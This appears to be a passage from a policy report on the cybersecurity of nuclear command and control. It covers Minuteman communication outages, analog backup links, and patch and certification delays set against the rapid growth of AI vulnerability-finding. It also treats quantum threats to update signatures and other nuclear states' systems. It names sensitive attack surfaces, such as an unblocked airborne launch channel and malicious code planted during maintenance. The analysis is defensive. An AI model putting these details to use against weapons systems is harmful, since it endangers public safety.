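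Security cameras showed that the missiles were still in their silos. The crews took about 45 minutes to find and isolate the fault. They regained contact with all 50 missiles once they shut down the faulty center, General Frank Klotz said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Closer to the Root Cause*.

Having five centers protected the squadron if one failed, but all five depended on the same line. Having more centers also made losing that line more likely, because a loose card in any of them could jam it. If each center had a 1 percent chance of jamming the line in a given year, the squadron would have nearly a 5 percent chance of losing it.

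After the similar failure in 1998, investigators recommended a new installation procedure for the cards and a study of possible hardware changes, but the Air Force did not follow all of their advice. Borja writes that after 2010 it paid for updated software, equipment to detect jamming on the line, and hardware to hold the cards in place.

The failure also removed a safeguard against launch commands sent by radio. Each missile has an antenna that can receive these commands from an aircraft. The underground centers normally send a continuous signal that blocks them, but could not do so during the failure. Borja concludes that if someone had copied and broadcast the airborne launch command, the crews on the ground could not have stopped it.

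The equipment that lets the missiles accept commands from the air illustrates the always/never problem. The missiles have to accept these commands when the ground centers go silent, because an attack may have destroyed the centers. But a loose circuit card can also cause that silence, and an intruder could cause it too.

People still disagree about how serious the event was. An Air Force spokesman said the public was never in danger, according to *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010). The Federation of American Scientists' *Nonsense about New START and ICBMs* agreed that it was no "big deal", partly because aircraft could still have launched the missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that John Noonan, a former launch officer, told a panel it was a big deal and a serious reliability problem. In 300 alerts, he had lost contact with a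 single missile three or four times.

The Federation was right that the country could still retaliate, but Borja was worried by the same open airborne channel that reassured the Federation. Blair's 2017 article *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked*, available from Asharq Al-Awsat, goes further and describes the missiles as ready to fire on receiving a short stream of code from any source. That makes an attack sound easier than it would have been, because a Minuteman will not accept a launch command until it has received an unlock code that comes with the order, as Blair himself had explained three years earlier. An intruder would presumably have needed that code as well as a transmitter and the right signal format. There is no public evidence that anyone tried.

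### Keeping an analog link beside the digital ones

One response to the risks of digital equipment is to keep a simple older link as a backup. In the simplest version, an officer would hear the order over an analog radio, write it down and compare it with a sealed paper authenticator. Because the radio would run no software, a malformed message could not crash it and a bad update could not disable it. A flaw that an AI model found in the new network would not help an attacker disrupt the radio.

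Old digital networks offer weaker protection than analog channels because they also run software. But their software differs from that of the new networks, so a single flaw is less likely to disable both. This is a good reason to keep an old network for a while, even if one doubts that its age makes it secure.

An enemy can still jam an analog link, and anyone who obtains the codes can imitate a genuine order by voice. The link also offers no protection if a president gives a real order based on a false warning.

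As with the old floppy-disk network, parts and skilled technicians would probably be harder to find than money. The Air Force would also have to test the link often, because a broken backup may go unnoticed until someone needs it. If a backup has a 10 percent chance of breaking each year and technicians test it once a year, it will be broken about 5 percent of the time. With monthly tests, the figure falls to about 0.4 percent. Crews would need practice too, because it is easy to make mistakes when writing down a code by hand with missiles on their way.

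The bigger danger is that the links share something, such as codes, whose compromise could affect them all, however varied the radios. During the Cold War, an officer named Christopher Cooke gave the Soviet Union secrets about the Titan II missile. According to Blair, the damage extended to the whole nuclear force, because all of it used the same codes. Cooke also compromised the word that marked every launch order, which could have let Soviet listeners recognize an order before American crews had finished authenticating it.

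Shared staff can also undo the separation between the digital network and its analog backup. If the same technician services both links, a bribe or an infected laptop could affect both. Suppliers are harder to keep separate, because two companies may unknowingly buy the same chip or use the same free software library. The analog radio and the digital network may also feed messages into the same computer, where a single flaw could disable both links.

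An analog link for short launch orders still seems worth keeping if it has its own codes, technicians and power supply and ends at a person instead of a computer. Old and new missiles will be in service together for years, so the Air Force will have to maintain some older equipment anyway. The Air Force should be wary of letting such a link send commands directly to the missiles, as the airborne system does, because a forged command would then bypass the crew. To test how separate the links are, inspectors could pick one code, supplier, technician or building at a time, assume that an enemy controls it, and count the links that still work.

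## Fifty-year service lives: can flaws be fixed as fast as AI finds them?

Nuclear equipment has to stay secure for as long as it is in service, which is often much longer than planned. The Air Force deployed the Minuteman III in 1970 and expected to use it for ten years. It later planned to retire the missile in 2036. Because of problems with the replacement missile, Sentinel, it may now need the Minuteman III until 2050 and would have to keep flight-testing it until 2045, according to GAO's *ICBM Modernization* (2025).

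In 2021, the head of STRATCOM said there was "no more margin" to keep the Minuteman III going (Liang 2025, *GAO*). The program office now considers it feasible to operate the missile until 2050. The office told GAO that the missile itself was performing well, but that ground electronics, down to individual resistors and capacitors, might degrade too far.

GAO reported in February 2026 that Sentinel's first flight had slipped about four years, to March 2028, though by September the program hoped to fly in 2027. When the Air Force compared the cost of Sentinel with the cost of extending the Minuteman's life, it assumed the country would need ICBMs through 2075. Some of the software Sentinel's programmers are writing now could therefore still be in use almost 50 years from now.

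AI models improve within months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates them, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours they take a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for the best public models. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, reports a similar British government estimate for hacking skills, a doubling every four months.

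The trend is more certain than the task lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every reanalysis of METR's data, but the task lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that such measurements greatly overstate what AI can do in messy real work. At an 80 percent success rate, task-length estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

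Naam's objection is a good reason to doubt that a model could run a long campaign inside an unfamiliar military network. It applies less to searching a program for flaws on a test bench, where the model can check an answer by testing whether it crashes the program.

### Why a nuclear patch takes so long

Suppose a researcher discloses a flaw in a software library that the imaginary message terminal uses. The times below are invented because the real ones are not public.

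| Stage | Time | Main reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether the terminal has the flaw | 1 month | The contractor may lack an accurate list of components |
| Write the patch and test it | 4 months | Engineers have to check that old functions still work |
| Certify the new version | 10 months | Independent specialists look for any effect on nuclear safety |
| Install it everywhere | 3 months | Silos are remote, and some submarines are at sea |

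The whole process takes 18 months. If METR's trend continued, the length of task a model can complete would double five times in that period. A model that can now do 27 hours of work would be followed by one that could do 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

Certification takes so long partly because a patch can break the terminal, for example by making it discard genuine orders of exactly 200 characters. The Air Force has long used nuclear safety cross-check analysis, in which specialists who did not write the software look for ways it could contribute to an unauthorized launch. Testers also have to confirm that a genuine order still gets through.

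Installation has to fit around alert duty. The Minuteman force has 450 silos and 45 launch control centers, each responsible for ten silos. STRATCOM requires a certain number of missiles to be ready at all times, which limits how many the Air Force can take out of service at once. Technicians opening a silo also need armed guards. Submarines on patrol have to wait until they return to port.

Civilian operators of industrial equipment have similar difficulties. A survey cited by IAPS found that only 15 percent of 150 organizations installed patches at least once a month. Nearly half blamed a shortage of staff or expertise, and about as many worried about shutting down their equipment.

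Some of the caution about patching quickly is justified. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, the NSA and Apple within about a week. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) cites reporting that suggests hurried patches caused the outages.

AI-written patches can cause trouble too. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to fix six complicated flaws. The models seldom closed every known route of attack without changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. Newer models probably do better, but certification should catch mistakes like these.

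Attackers don't have to certify anything. The average time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first confirmed attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026, according to data cited by IAPS. The real drop is probably smaller. If the data group flaws by year of disclosure, the 2018 average can include attacks that came years later, while the 2026 average includes only flaws that were attacked soon after disclosure.

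More direct evidence shows that attackers can be very fast. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck set up decoy copies of a medical records program, and attackers began exploiting five newly cataloged flaws within 24 hours. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers think AI may be making it easier to study a published patch and attack those who haven't installed it than to find a new flaw. A nuclear system that contains commercial software could be exposed in this way for the whole 18 months, though an attacker would still need a route into it.

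### Finding and fixing in 2026

The best public data on finding and fixing software flaws come from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source software and reports flaws to the people who maintain each program. Few findings had led to a patch by November 2, 2026, according to Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard.

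| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patch released | 629 |

Critics give an even lower figure for patches. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings marked only 217 flaws as fixed, while another 4,866 had reached maintainers. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) notes that Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings in two months but marked only 15 more as fixed.

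KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains that the figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. It also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and that neither figure includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products.

Even by the higher figure, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. This is partly because more than half of the ledger's entries were less than two months old. Human review also limits the pace of fixes. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company cannot check findings as fast as its models produce them.

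Outside firms confirmed 94 percent of the findings they reviewed, but unreviewed reports can be much less accurate. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities. For a missile program, each such report could take up days of a scarce specialist's time.

The number of known flaws is also rising far beyond Anthropic's work. VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries in the public catalog of software flaws by November 13, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of them, and that share has stayed steady, so the doubled total means roughly 1,400 exploited flaws instead of about 670. Additions to the US government's narrower list of exploited flaws rose by only 37 percent from a year earlier, according to Hinton's *Vulnerability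 Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (2026).

The 1.4 percent figure is not a sound estimate of the chance that a flaw in a launch network would be useful to an enemy. Criminals can choose among 100,000 flaws and prefer those that are easy and profitable to exploit. A government targeting one network has to use whatever flaws that network has, and it would try to keep any attack secret. The public catalog also leaves out flaws in classified programs.

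### How much the last few flaws matter

Suppose the Air Force has fixed 95 percent of the flaws ever present in a launch terminal. A spy has an old copy of the program and finds 20 flaws in it at random. The chance that at least one of them still works is:

1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 64 percent

If the Air Force had fixed 99 percent of the flaws, the chance would be about 18 percent. If it had fixed 99.9 percent, the chance would be 2 percent. A spy with the current version would do better, because every flaw they found would be unfixed.

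An owner can end up at 95 percent even without neglecting any flaw. If engineers find 40 flaws a year and take 18 months to fix each one, the number awaiting repair at any time is:

40 × 1.5 = 60

After 30 years they will have found 1,200 flaws, and the 60 awaiting repair are 5 percent of that total. If they cut the repair time to three months, only ten flaws will be waiting, and the spy's chance will fall from 64 percent to about 15 percent. Speeding up certification could therefore improve security more than finding more flaws would. AI may help speed it up, since the agents that verified the xv6 operating system repaired its proofs within hours of a change.

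Some commanders will have to work with systems they know are flawed. In Small Wars Journal's *Claude Mythos Preview and the Erosion of Cyber Defense* (2026), Travis Veillon argues that military units should assume their data may be compromised and check anything important through another channel. This advice suits a supply officer, who can telephone to ask whether the fuel has arrived, but a president with 15 minutes to respond to a warning has far less opportunity to check.

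The owner of a launch terminal may do better to block access to a flaw while the patch is being certified. Technicians could disconnect a maintenance port, turn off a function that crews rarely use, or have an officer inspect incoming files on a separate machine. These measures are much quicker if engineers have had them certified in advance.

### Searching a program that does not change

The best reason for optimism is that any program contains a limited number of flaws. In *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), researchers at the security group Cisco Talos apply this argument to software in general. According to Hinton, they expect the surge in discoveries to level off once AI has worked through old code.

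The argument is stronger for a launch program that rarely changes. Its owner has the source code, the manuals and working equipment, while an attacker may have to reconstruct all three. Searching for flaws is also cheap by military standards. Anthropic spent less than $20,000 on its search of OpenBSD, and the Air Force could spend a hundred times that on one terminal every year without noticeably raising the cost of its nuclear programs.

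Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each year's search finds 60 percent of those that remain. If engineers fix everything they find, 40 flaws are left after the first year, then 16, 6, 3 and 1. But if upgrades add ten new flaws a year, the number never falls below about seven, even though engineers still fix everything they find.

Real searches will be less regular, because a new model may find kinds of flaws that older ones always missed. Anthropic reports that models found under 20 percent of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026. An owner who searched a program thoroughly in early 2025 and then stopped would have missed most of what a newer model could find.

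Secret programs also get less help from outsiders in finding flaws. Exploits for undisclosed flaws have historically stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years, according to RAND research cited in Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026). AI should shorten that period for popular software, because many people are searching the same code. Few outsiders can search a launch terminal's code, so an enemy's exploit could last for decades unless the owner keeps looking for flaws.

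Old programs are sometimes updated, as SACCS, the floppy-disk network, was. But IAPS notes that when the original developer no longer supports a system, its owner may learn of a flaw that nobody can fix.

### Source code and access to AI models

A government can make full use of AI only if it has the source code, which it does not automatically get when it buys a weapon. Under the Pentagon's long-standing contract rules, the government's rights depend largely on who paid to develop the software. It usually has broad rights to code written entirely with public money, but for commercial products it generally gets the same license as other customers. Rights to the code are also of little use if the contract did not require the supplier to deliver a copy.

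For a system that may last 50 years, the contract should require the source code, the tests, and the exact compiler and other tools needed to rebuild the program. Engineers in 2060 will need to prove that the stored code produces the same program that is running in the silos. The contract should also let the government search the code with any AI model and hire another company to repair it. These rights are cheapest to obtain while suppliers are competing for the work. Decades later, the original supplier may no longer exist, or it may be the only company able to make a patch and can charge a high price for it.

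Access to the strongest models has been uneven. Anthropic gave about 50 partner organizations access to Mythos in April 2026, and in June it was still deciding who could join them. Davison (2026), in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, reports that Anthropic was expanding the program after the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws. These limits kept Mythos from many attackers, but also from defenders outside the program. IAPS noted that the early partners were mostly large technology companies and did not appear to include major makers of industrial control equipment. A small company that makes circuit boards for missiles would have been even less likely to get access.

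By October, Anthropic had reorganized its programs for defenders into three levels of access, Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. OpenAI and Anthropic both have programs that loosen the limits on hacking tasks for approved users. Defenders need these looser limits because building an exploit is often the surest way to tell whether a flaw is dangerous.

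Engineers can't upload classified code to a company's ordinary cloud service, so they need a copy of the model on a secure network, as the agencies that tested Mythos on classified systems presumably had. They also need to replace that copy regularly, because a two-year-old model could be far behind the one an attacker is using.

Restricting access gives defenders only a short head start. IAPS cites an estimate that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones, which would put them at the level of Mythos by November 2026. That is enough time to search a launch program thoroughly, but certifying a single patch would take longer in the hypothetical timetable above.

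### Encryption that has to last for decades

An encryption method can also become unsafe while a weapon is in service. A large enough quantum computer could break the most common kinds of public-key encryption and digital signatures. Methods in which both sides share a secret key are less vulnerable. The best known general quantum attack would need about 2<sup>128</sup> steps to find a 256-bit key, which is far too many to be practical.

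The danger depends on how long the information has to stay secret. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test. Let *x* be the number of years the information must stay secret, *y* the years it will take to replace the encryption, and *z* the years until an enemy has a suitable quantum computer. There is a problem if:

*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose a weapon design must stay secret for 25 years, new encryption will take ten years to install, and a quantum computer that can break the current encryption arrives in 20. The secrecy period and the installation time add up to 35 years, which is longer than 20, so an enemy who records messages now could read them while they still matter. A launch order needs to stay secret only briefly, so recording it for later is much less useful.

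Software updates are a greater worry for launch systems. The message terminal uses a public key to check the signature on each update. With a quantum computer, an enemy could calculate the matching secret key and sign malicious software that the terminal would accept. If the public key or the signature method is built into a chip, the Air Force would have to replace the chip in every terminal before an enemy could do this.

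The US government published its first standards for quantum-resistant encryption and signatures in 2024, and the Air Force's new very-low-frequency receiver already works with new cryptographic standards. But cryptographers have had less time to test newer methods. In 2022, researchers broke SIKE, a candidate for a later standard, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. A terminal meant to last 50 years should therefore let engineers change its encryption more than once.

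Sound mathematics does not protect against programming errors either. The flaws on Anthropic's dashboard include a memory error in one library's code for ML-DSA, a new quantum-resistant signature standard. Another flaw, in a different library, let attackers forge the certificates that computers use to identify one another. AI could find errors like these long before anyone has a quantum computer that can break the underlying mathematics.

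### Maintaining two missiles at once

This work will roughly double while the Air Force operates both the Minuteman III and Sentinel. Engineers will need two lists of components and two sets of test equipment, and each missile's patches will need separate certification. The two systems probably share little software, so a patch for one will rarely fix flaws in the other.

The Air Force plans to assign each launch officer and maintenance technician to either Minuteman III or Sentinel. In January 2025 it estimated that it would need 19 percent more launch officers and 10 percent more technicians in the busiest years of the changeover, according to GAO. It expected those years to be 2028 and 2029, but Sentinel's delays will probably move them.

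Rapid hiring will not solve the problem, because training a missile technician takes about six years. Bank of America, by contrast, was able to bring in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found, as Hendrix and Faler mention. When GAO examined the transition, the Air Force also had no overall plan for managing its risks, though the Pentagon agreed to produce one.

According to Liang, General Gebara said in August 2025 that with new silos for Sentinel, the Air Force would not have to take Minuteman missiles off duty to make room for construction. That should help, but it also means more old equipment can stay in use while the new equipment arrives, which adds to the maintenance work.

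Representative John Garamendi, a critic of Sentinel, told Liang that it was wasteful to spend billions on a new missile when the existing one could last 25 more years. Canceling Sentinel would avoid the double load, but keeping the Minuteman that long would still mean replacing some of its electronics, and the replacements would bring new software to check. The Air Force says a long-term life extension does not make sense.

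If both missiles stay, the Air Force could save effort by changing the Minuteman's software only to fix security flaws or keep the missile working. It could also base its response to each flaw on how long a squadron will keep the Minuteman. If a patch takes 18 months, disconnecting the vulnerable port may be enough for a squadron that will switch to Sentinel in a year, but a squadron that will keep the Minuteman until the 2040s needs the patch.

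## What the other nuclear-armed states have digitized

Much less is public about the other eight nuclear-armed states, none of which appears to publish anything like the GAO and DOT&E reports on American weapons. The best starting point is a series of country papers that the Nautilus Institute and Technology for Global Security published in 2019. Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues (2019), summarizing a related workshop of fifty specialists, found that national systems are technically dissimilar and have no common performance standards. They counted fourteen countries with NC3 systems, five more than have nuclear weapons, presumably because they included the NATO members that host American bombs.

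| Country | Who can order a launch | Main delivery systems | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Prime minister | Submarines | Detailed on procedure, poor on software |
| France | President | Submarines and aircraft | Thin and partly contradictory |
| Russia | President; two other officials also hold code terminals | Land missiles, submarines, bombers | Names and purposes of systems, little on performance |
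| China | Top party and military leaders | Mostly land missiles | Military textbooks and newspapers, often dated |
| India | Council led by the prime minister | Land missiles, aircraft, submarines | One short official statement from 2003 |
| Pakistan | Authority led by the prime minister | Land missiles and aircraft | Mostly former officials' accounts |
| Israel | Not public | Aircraft, land missiles, probably submarines | Almost none |
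| North Korea | Kim Jong Un | Mostly land missiles | State media and a 2022 law |

### United Kingdom

A British launch order normally starts in a bunker deep under the Ministry of Defence in London. Gower (2019), a retired rear admiral who was closely involved in running the system, describes the next steps in *United Kingdom*, using only information that was already public. Two authorized people handle the message at every stage. It goes out over several radio paths, using encryption reserved for this purpose, and at least one path should survive a nuclear attack on the country. On the submarine, two officers, neither of them the captain, decode it with separate sets of codes.

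A missile submarine on patrol receives messages but does not transmit, because a signal could give away its position. Malicious software on board would therefore have great difficulty reporting to its makers, but the boat still takes in data. According to Gower, missile submarines also use high-capacity links in peacetime, many of them shared with allies. He doesn't say whether the equipment for those links is connected to the launch system.

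By the end of 2008, the Royal Navy had installed a new Windows-based command system, which runs on ordinary computer hardware, across its submarine fleet. Press reports usually describe the software as a variant of Windows XP, which Microsoft stopped supporting in 2014. The system combines sensor data into a picture of nearby ships and helps direct torpedoes. A flaw in Windows could leave a submarine unable to defend itself or force it to return to port, but it would not by itself let anyone fire a Trident missile, because a separate, American-designed system prepares the missiles for launch.

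In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware disabled computers across Britain's health service. Michael Fallon, then defense secretary, would not say which software the country's nuclear-armed submarines used, but he said they were safe and operated in isolation on patrol. *Hacking UK Trident*, published a few weeks later by the British American Security Information Council, a think tank, replied that malicious code could get aboard during construction, maintenance or a software update in port and do its damage later without a connection. Fallon's answer was reasonable for WannaCry, which spread over networks, but the think tank's objection is stronger when the attacker is a foreign government, since Stuxnet had already worked in much the way the report described.

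Britain also depends on the United States for its missiles. It has title to 58 Tridents in a common pool, which Americans store and maintain at a base in Georgia. The launch order travels only through British channels, so Washington can't block it, but a hidden flaw in the missile's electronics would affect both countries. The Royal Navy test-fires a Trident only once every several years, and its tests in 2016 and 2024 both failed. Britain relies largely on the much more frequent American tests for evidence that the missile works.

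The simplest part of the British system is a letter that each prime minister writes by hand to every missile submarine captain, to be opened only if an attack appears to have destroyed the government. The letter is kept in a safe, so hackers can't alter it remotely. But the arrangement means that British missiles have no permissive action links, and that each submarine leaves port with everything it needs to launch. Prolonged radio silence is one possible sign that the government is gone, and an intruder could cause it. Gower says the captain must first complete a long, multi-step process, which should make a mistake much less likely.

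Robert Forsyth, a former submarine commander, wrote in a reply published below Gower's paper that when he served on missile submarines, he and a fellow officer had agreed not to fire unless they had positive signs that Britain was under attack. Gower called this insubordination. The agreement was also an extra check against a forged or mistaken order, one that would not have appeared on any diagram of the network.

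Gower writes that the system has never failed to deliver a test firing message in more than 50 years. Test messages use separate encryption and dummy data so that nobody can confuse them with real ones. Malicious code could detect the same differences and leave test messages alone, so the test record is weak evidence that the system is safe from sabotage.

### France

France's president controls its nuclear weapons, and several dedicated networks carry the orders. RAMSES is a protected network on land, TRANSOUM reaches submarines, and SYDEREC is the last-resort backup. French budget papers show that the government has paid to renew these networks in stages, but contain little detail about the equipment. Outsiders can't tell how much commercial software the new versions contain or whether the networks have any of it in common. If they do, a single flaw could affect more than one network, and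 having three would protect France less than it seems.

Pelopidas's *France* discusses mismanagement, accidents, and the inadequate transfer of launch codes. He concludes that researchers know little about some key components or have "partial and conflicting accounts" of them. A 2025 survey of the French arsenal, reposted by MR Online (2025), found much less information on command and communications than is available for the United States or Britain. France also blurs its military sites on Google Earth more than any other nuclear-armed state does.

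### Russia

Kazbek is the computer system that carries permission to use Russian nuclear weapons. Its portable briefcase terminals, called Cheget, are Russia's version of the American "football". The president, the defense minister and the chief of the general staff each have one. Ryabikhin (2019) writes in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* that permission requires a code from at least two of the three. An attacker therefore could not forge an order with one stolen terminal, but could block the normal route for granting permission by disabling two.

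Russia has been digitizing the links below this level for years. Its officials said in the 2010s that the missile forces would move entirely to digital transmission by 2020, but outsiders have not been able to confirm that they did. According to Ryabikhin, the Yars missile came with a fourth generation of automated command equipment, and the first parts of a fifth were due after 2016. The fifth generation can send orders directly to missile launchers. Because orders pass through fewer command posts, they are less likely to get stuck, but fewer officers have a chance to notice a false one.

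Ryabikhin adds that the new system can send modern missiles their targets during flight. If so, the missiles need a receiver that still accepts instructions after launch, which gives an attacker another possible way in. Nobody can contact a Trident missile once it has left the submarine. Ryabikhin devotes only one sentence to the feature, though, and he may mean a quick change of target before launch.

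Perimeter, which Western writers call the "Dead Hand", is a backup in case an attack destroys Kazbek and the ordinary command posts. It launches special missiles that broadcast the firing order from above to silos and submarines, as the American radio missiles in Missouri were meant to do. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it was still on duty. Ryabikhin mentions unconfirmed reports that AI software runs Perimeter's central component, which monitors the situation through the system's own sensors. Russia has published nothing that would settle the important question of whether people must approve a launch.

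Automation in Russian command is best documented in the warning system. Its designers first planned to let operators check satellite images themselves, but later removed this option. They argued that top specialists had written and verified the program's rules, while an operator was less well trained and subject to emotion. The system now raises the threat level automatically, but an operator can use a separate channel to argue that a warning is wrong.

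Two past false alarms are a strong argument for keeping the operator. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false. In 1995, Russian radar picked up a Norwegian research rocket, and President Yeltsin and the others with nuclear briefcases followed it on their terminals. They realized the mistake after about eight minutes, perhaps two minutes before the deadline for a decision, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*. The designers' rules may be better than an average operator on an average day, but the designers could not have written rules for situations they failed to foresee.

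Old equipment was no safer in Russia. In 1997, Defense Minister Igor Rodionov wrote to Yeltsin that the command bunkers and warning system were falling apart and that nobody could guarantee that the controls were reliable. By late 2014 only three warning satellites remained. One had malfunctioned, and the other two provided coverage for only a few hours a day. Until Russia launched the first satellite of a new type in November 2015, it depended mainly on radar, which according to Ryabikhin detects a launch about a minute later than a satellite would.

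### China

China computerized its command system early for a country with such a small arsenal. In October 1985, the missile force used a microcomputer that could handle Chinese characters to relay a commander's instructions during a test launch. Similar machines became the nodes of a command network. Cunningham (2019) traces the network's growth in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China*, using military textbooks, officers' histories and the missile force's newspaper. By the early 2000s, commanders in Beijing could watch launch preparations by live video and bypass levels of the chain of command to send orders directly to a launch unit.

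The orders travel by radio, satellite and fiber-optic cable. China's missile force probably got its own fiber network in 1999, but it also seems to use cables built for both civilian and military use. The sharing was deliberate. In 1994, military leaders proposed that the civilian government build a modern network that the armed forces could use in wartime. Shared cables give China more routes than it could easily afford to build for missiles alone, but they also pass through equipment that civilian companies install and maintain.

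The separation is stricter inside a missile brigade's headquarters. Reports from 2014 describe four computer networks: one for command, one for general military information, one for office work, and one connected to the internet. Separate networks keep an infected email away from launch orders unless someone carries a file from one network to another, which is how agent.btz got into the Pentagon's classified network.

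China's simplest safeguards do not involve computers. If every communications link fails, an officer can carry the order to the missile unit in person. In peacetime, China has stored most of its warheads in tunnels in Shaanxi province, away from the missiles. A forged launch order can't cause a nuclear explosion if the missile has no warhead. Neither safeguard works well at sea, since no courier can reach a submarine on patrol. Cunningham notes that this may lead Chinese leaders to consider giving captains authority to launch in advance.

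China may be ending the separation of warheads from missiles on land too. In 2019 Cunningham thought a Chinese satellite warning system was about a decade away, but China has moved much faster. The Pentagon's December 2025 report on China's military says that Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command center within three or four minutes. It also describes plans to launch a counterstrike before enemy warheads arrive. Missiles can launch that quickly only if they already carry their warheads, so China would be giving up a strong physical barrier and depending more on software and sensors. China has said less about these capabilities. Its November 2025 white paper mentions early warning and rapid response, according to *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026).

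China's missile force has both nuclear and conventional missiles, and one type, the DF-26, can carry either warhead. A study that Saalman cites suggests nuclear orders would probably bypass the joint headquarters that run conventional campaigns. But data from warning sensors go to regional command posts that serve both kinds of forces. An enemy who hacked such a post to win a conventional battle might also blind part of China's nuclear warning system. Shabbir described the same danger for shared satellites.

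China also shows early signs of adopting AI for nuclear command. In 2019, Kania examined how the Chinese military might use AI for early warning and decision support, and quantum links for secure communications. Saalman quotes a Chinese specialist who worries that opaque AI in nuclear control systems would make leaders doubt those systems in an emergency. In 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In its 2025 white paper, China returned to an older, vaguer promise of human control over "relevant weapon systems".

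This account relies heavily on what China's military chooses to publish. A Washington Times opinion article (2019) praised Cunningham's research but called the mainstream view it summarized "almost certainly wrong", arguing that China and Russia hide their real plans behind disinformation. The article is right that textbooks can mislead, but routine newspaper stories about crews practicing with cables and radios are an unlikely place for deception, and many such stories would be hard to keep consistent over many years. These stories are probably reliable about what equipment exists, but much less so about how China would use it in a war.

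### India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

India's only detailed official statement on nuclear command dates from 2003. Only a political council under the prime minister can authorize a launch, and an executive council under the national security adviser carries out its decisions. The statement also mentions alternative chains of command for retaliation. In *Command and Control of Nuclear Weapons in India*, Ramana and Borja found an "extremely opaque public record" and a long rivalry between civilian officials and the military over control.

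Saalman found more about Indian technology in industry reports than in official ones. Manufacturers use AI in producing nuclear-capable missiles, and India's French-built Rafale fighters have an AI accelerator from Thales for processing imagery. A 2022 government report on military AI covered command systems and cybersecurity, among other topics, but did not contain the word "nuclear".

An accident in March 2022 is more informative about Indian practice than these documents are. During maintenance, India mistakenly fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. It carried no warhead, and the government dismissed three air force officers for not following procedure. As far as anyone has shown, the missile was not part of India's nuclear forces, but the accident shows that a maintenance error can launch a missile at a nuclear-armed neighbor without any hacking.

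The main public source on Pakistan's system is Feroz Khan, who served in the military office that manages the arsenal. In *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*, he describes a culture of secrecy and deliberate ambiguity. Pakistan opened a very-low-frequency radio station for submarines in 2016, but little is public about the computers behind it. Khan expects that as the system becomes more sophisticated, Pakistan will refine its arrangements for letting field commanders launch on their own. Narang (2019) argues in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* that every nuclear-armed state gives its forces the physical ability to launch at some point, and that states differ mainly in when. Once field units have that ability, a hacker can no longer prevent a launch by cutting their link to the capital, and the capital may not be able to prevent one either.

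Israel does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons, so it has published nothing about how it would order their use. Its aircraft are American and its submarines German, so any nuclear role for them would presumably depend on a mix of imported and Israeli software. This is inferred from the hardware and does not show what the command system itself uses.

A Carnegie Endowment article (2017) raised the questions of who in North Korea could physically launch a weapon without authorization and what could go wrong. Later announcements only partly answer them. A September 2022 law gives Kim Jong Un sole command but orders an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. In March 2023, state media announced "nuclear trigger", an integrated system for managing nuclear weapons, and said exercises had verified its security. No public information shows what the system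 consists of.

The law makes interference with North Korea's network unusually dangerous. An intruder who only wanted to prevent a launch might cut the link between Kim and his forces, and officers might take this as the attack the law describes. They could also mistake a serious fault in the new system for such an attack.

### Fewer ways in or fewer defenders?

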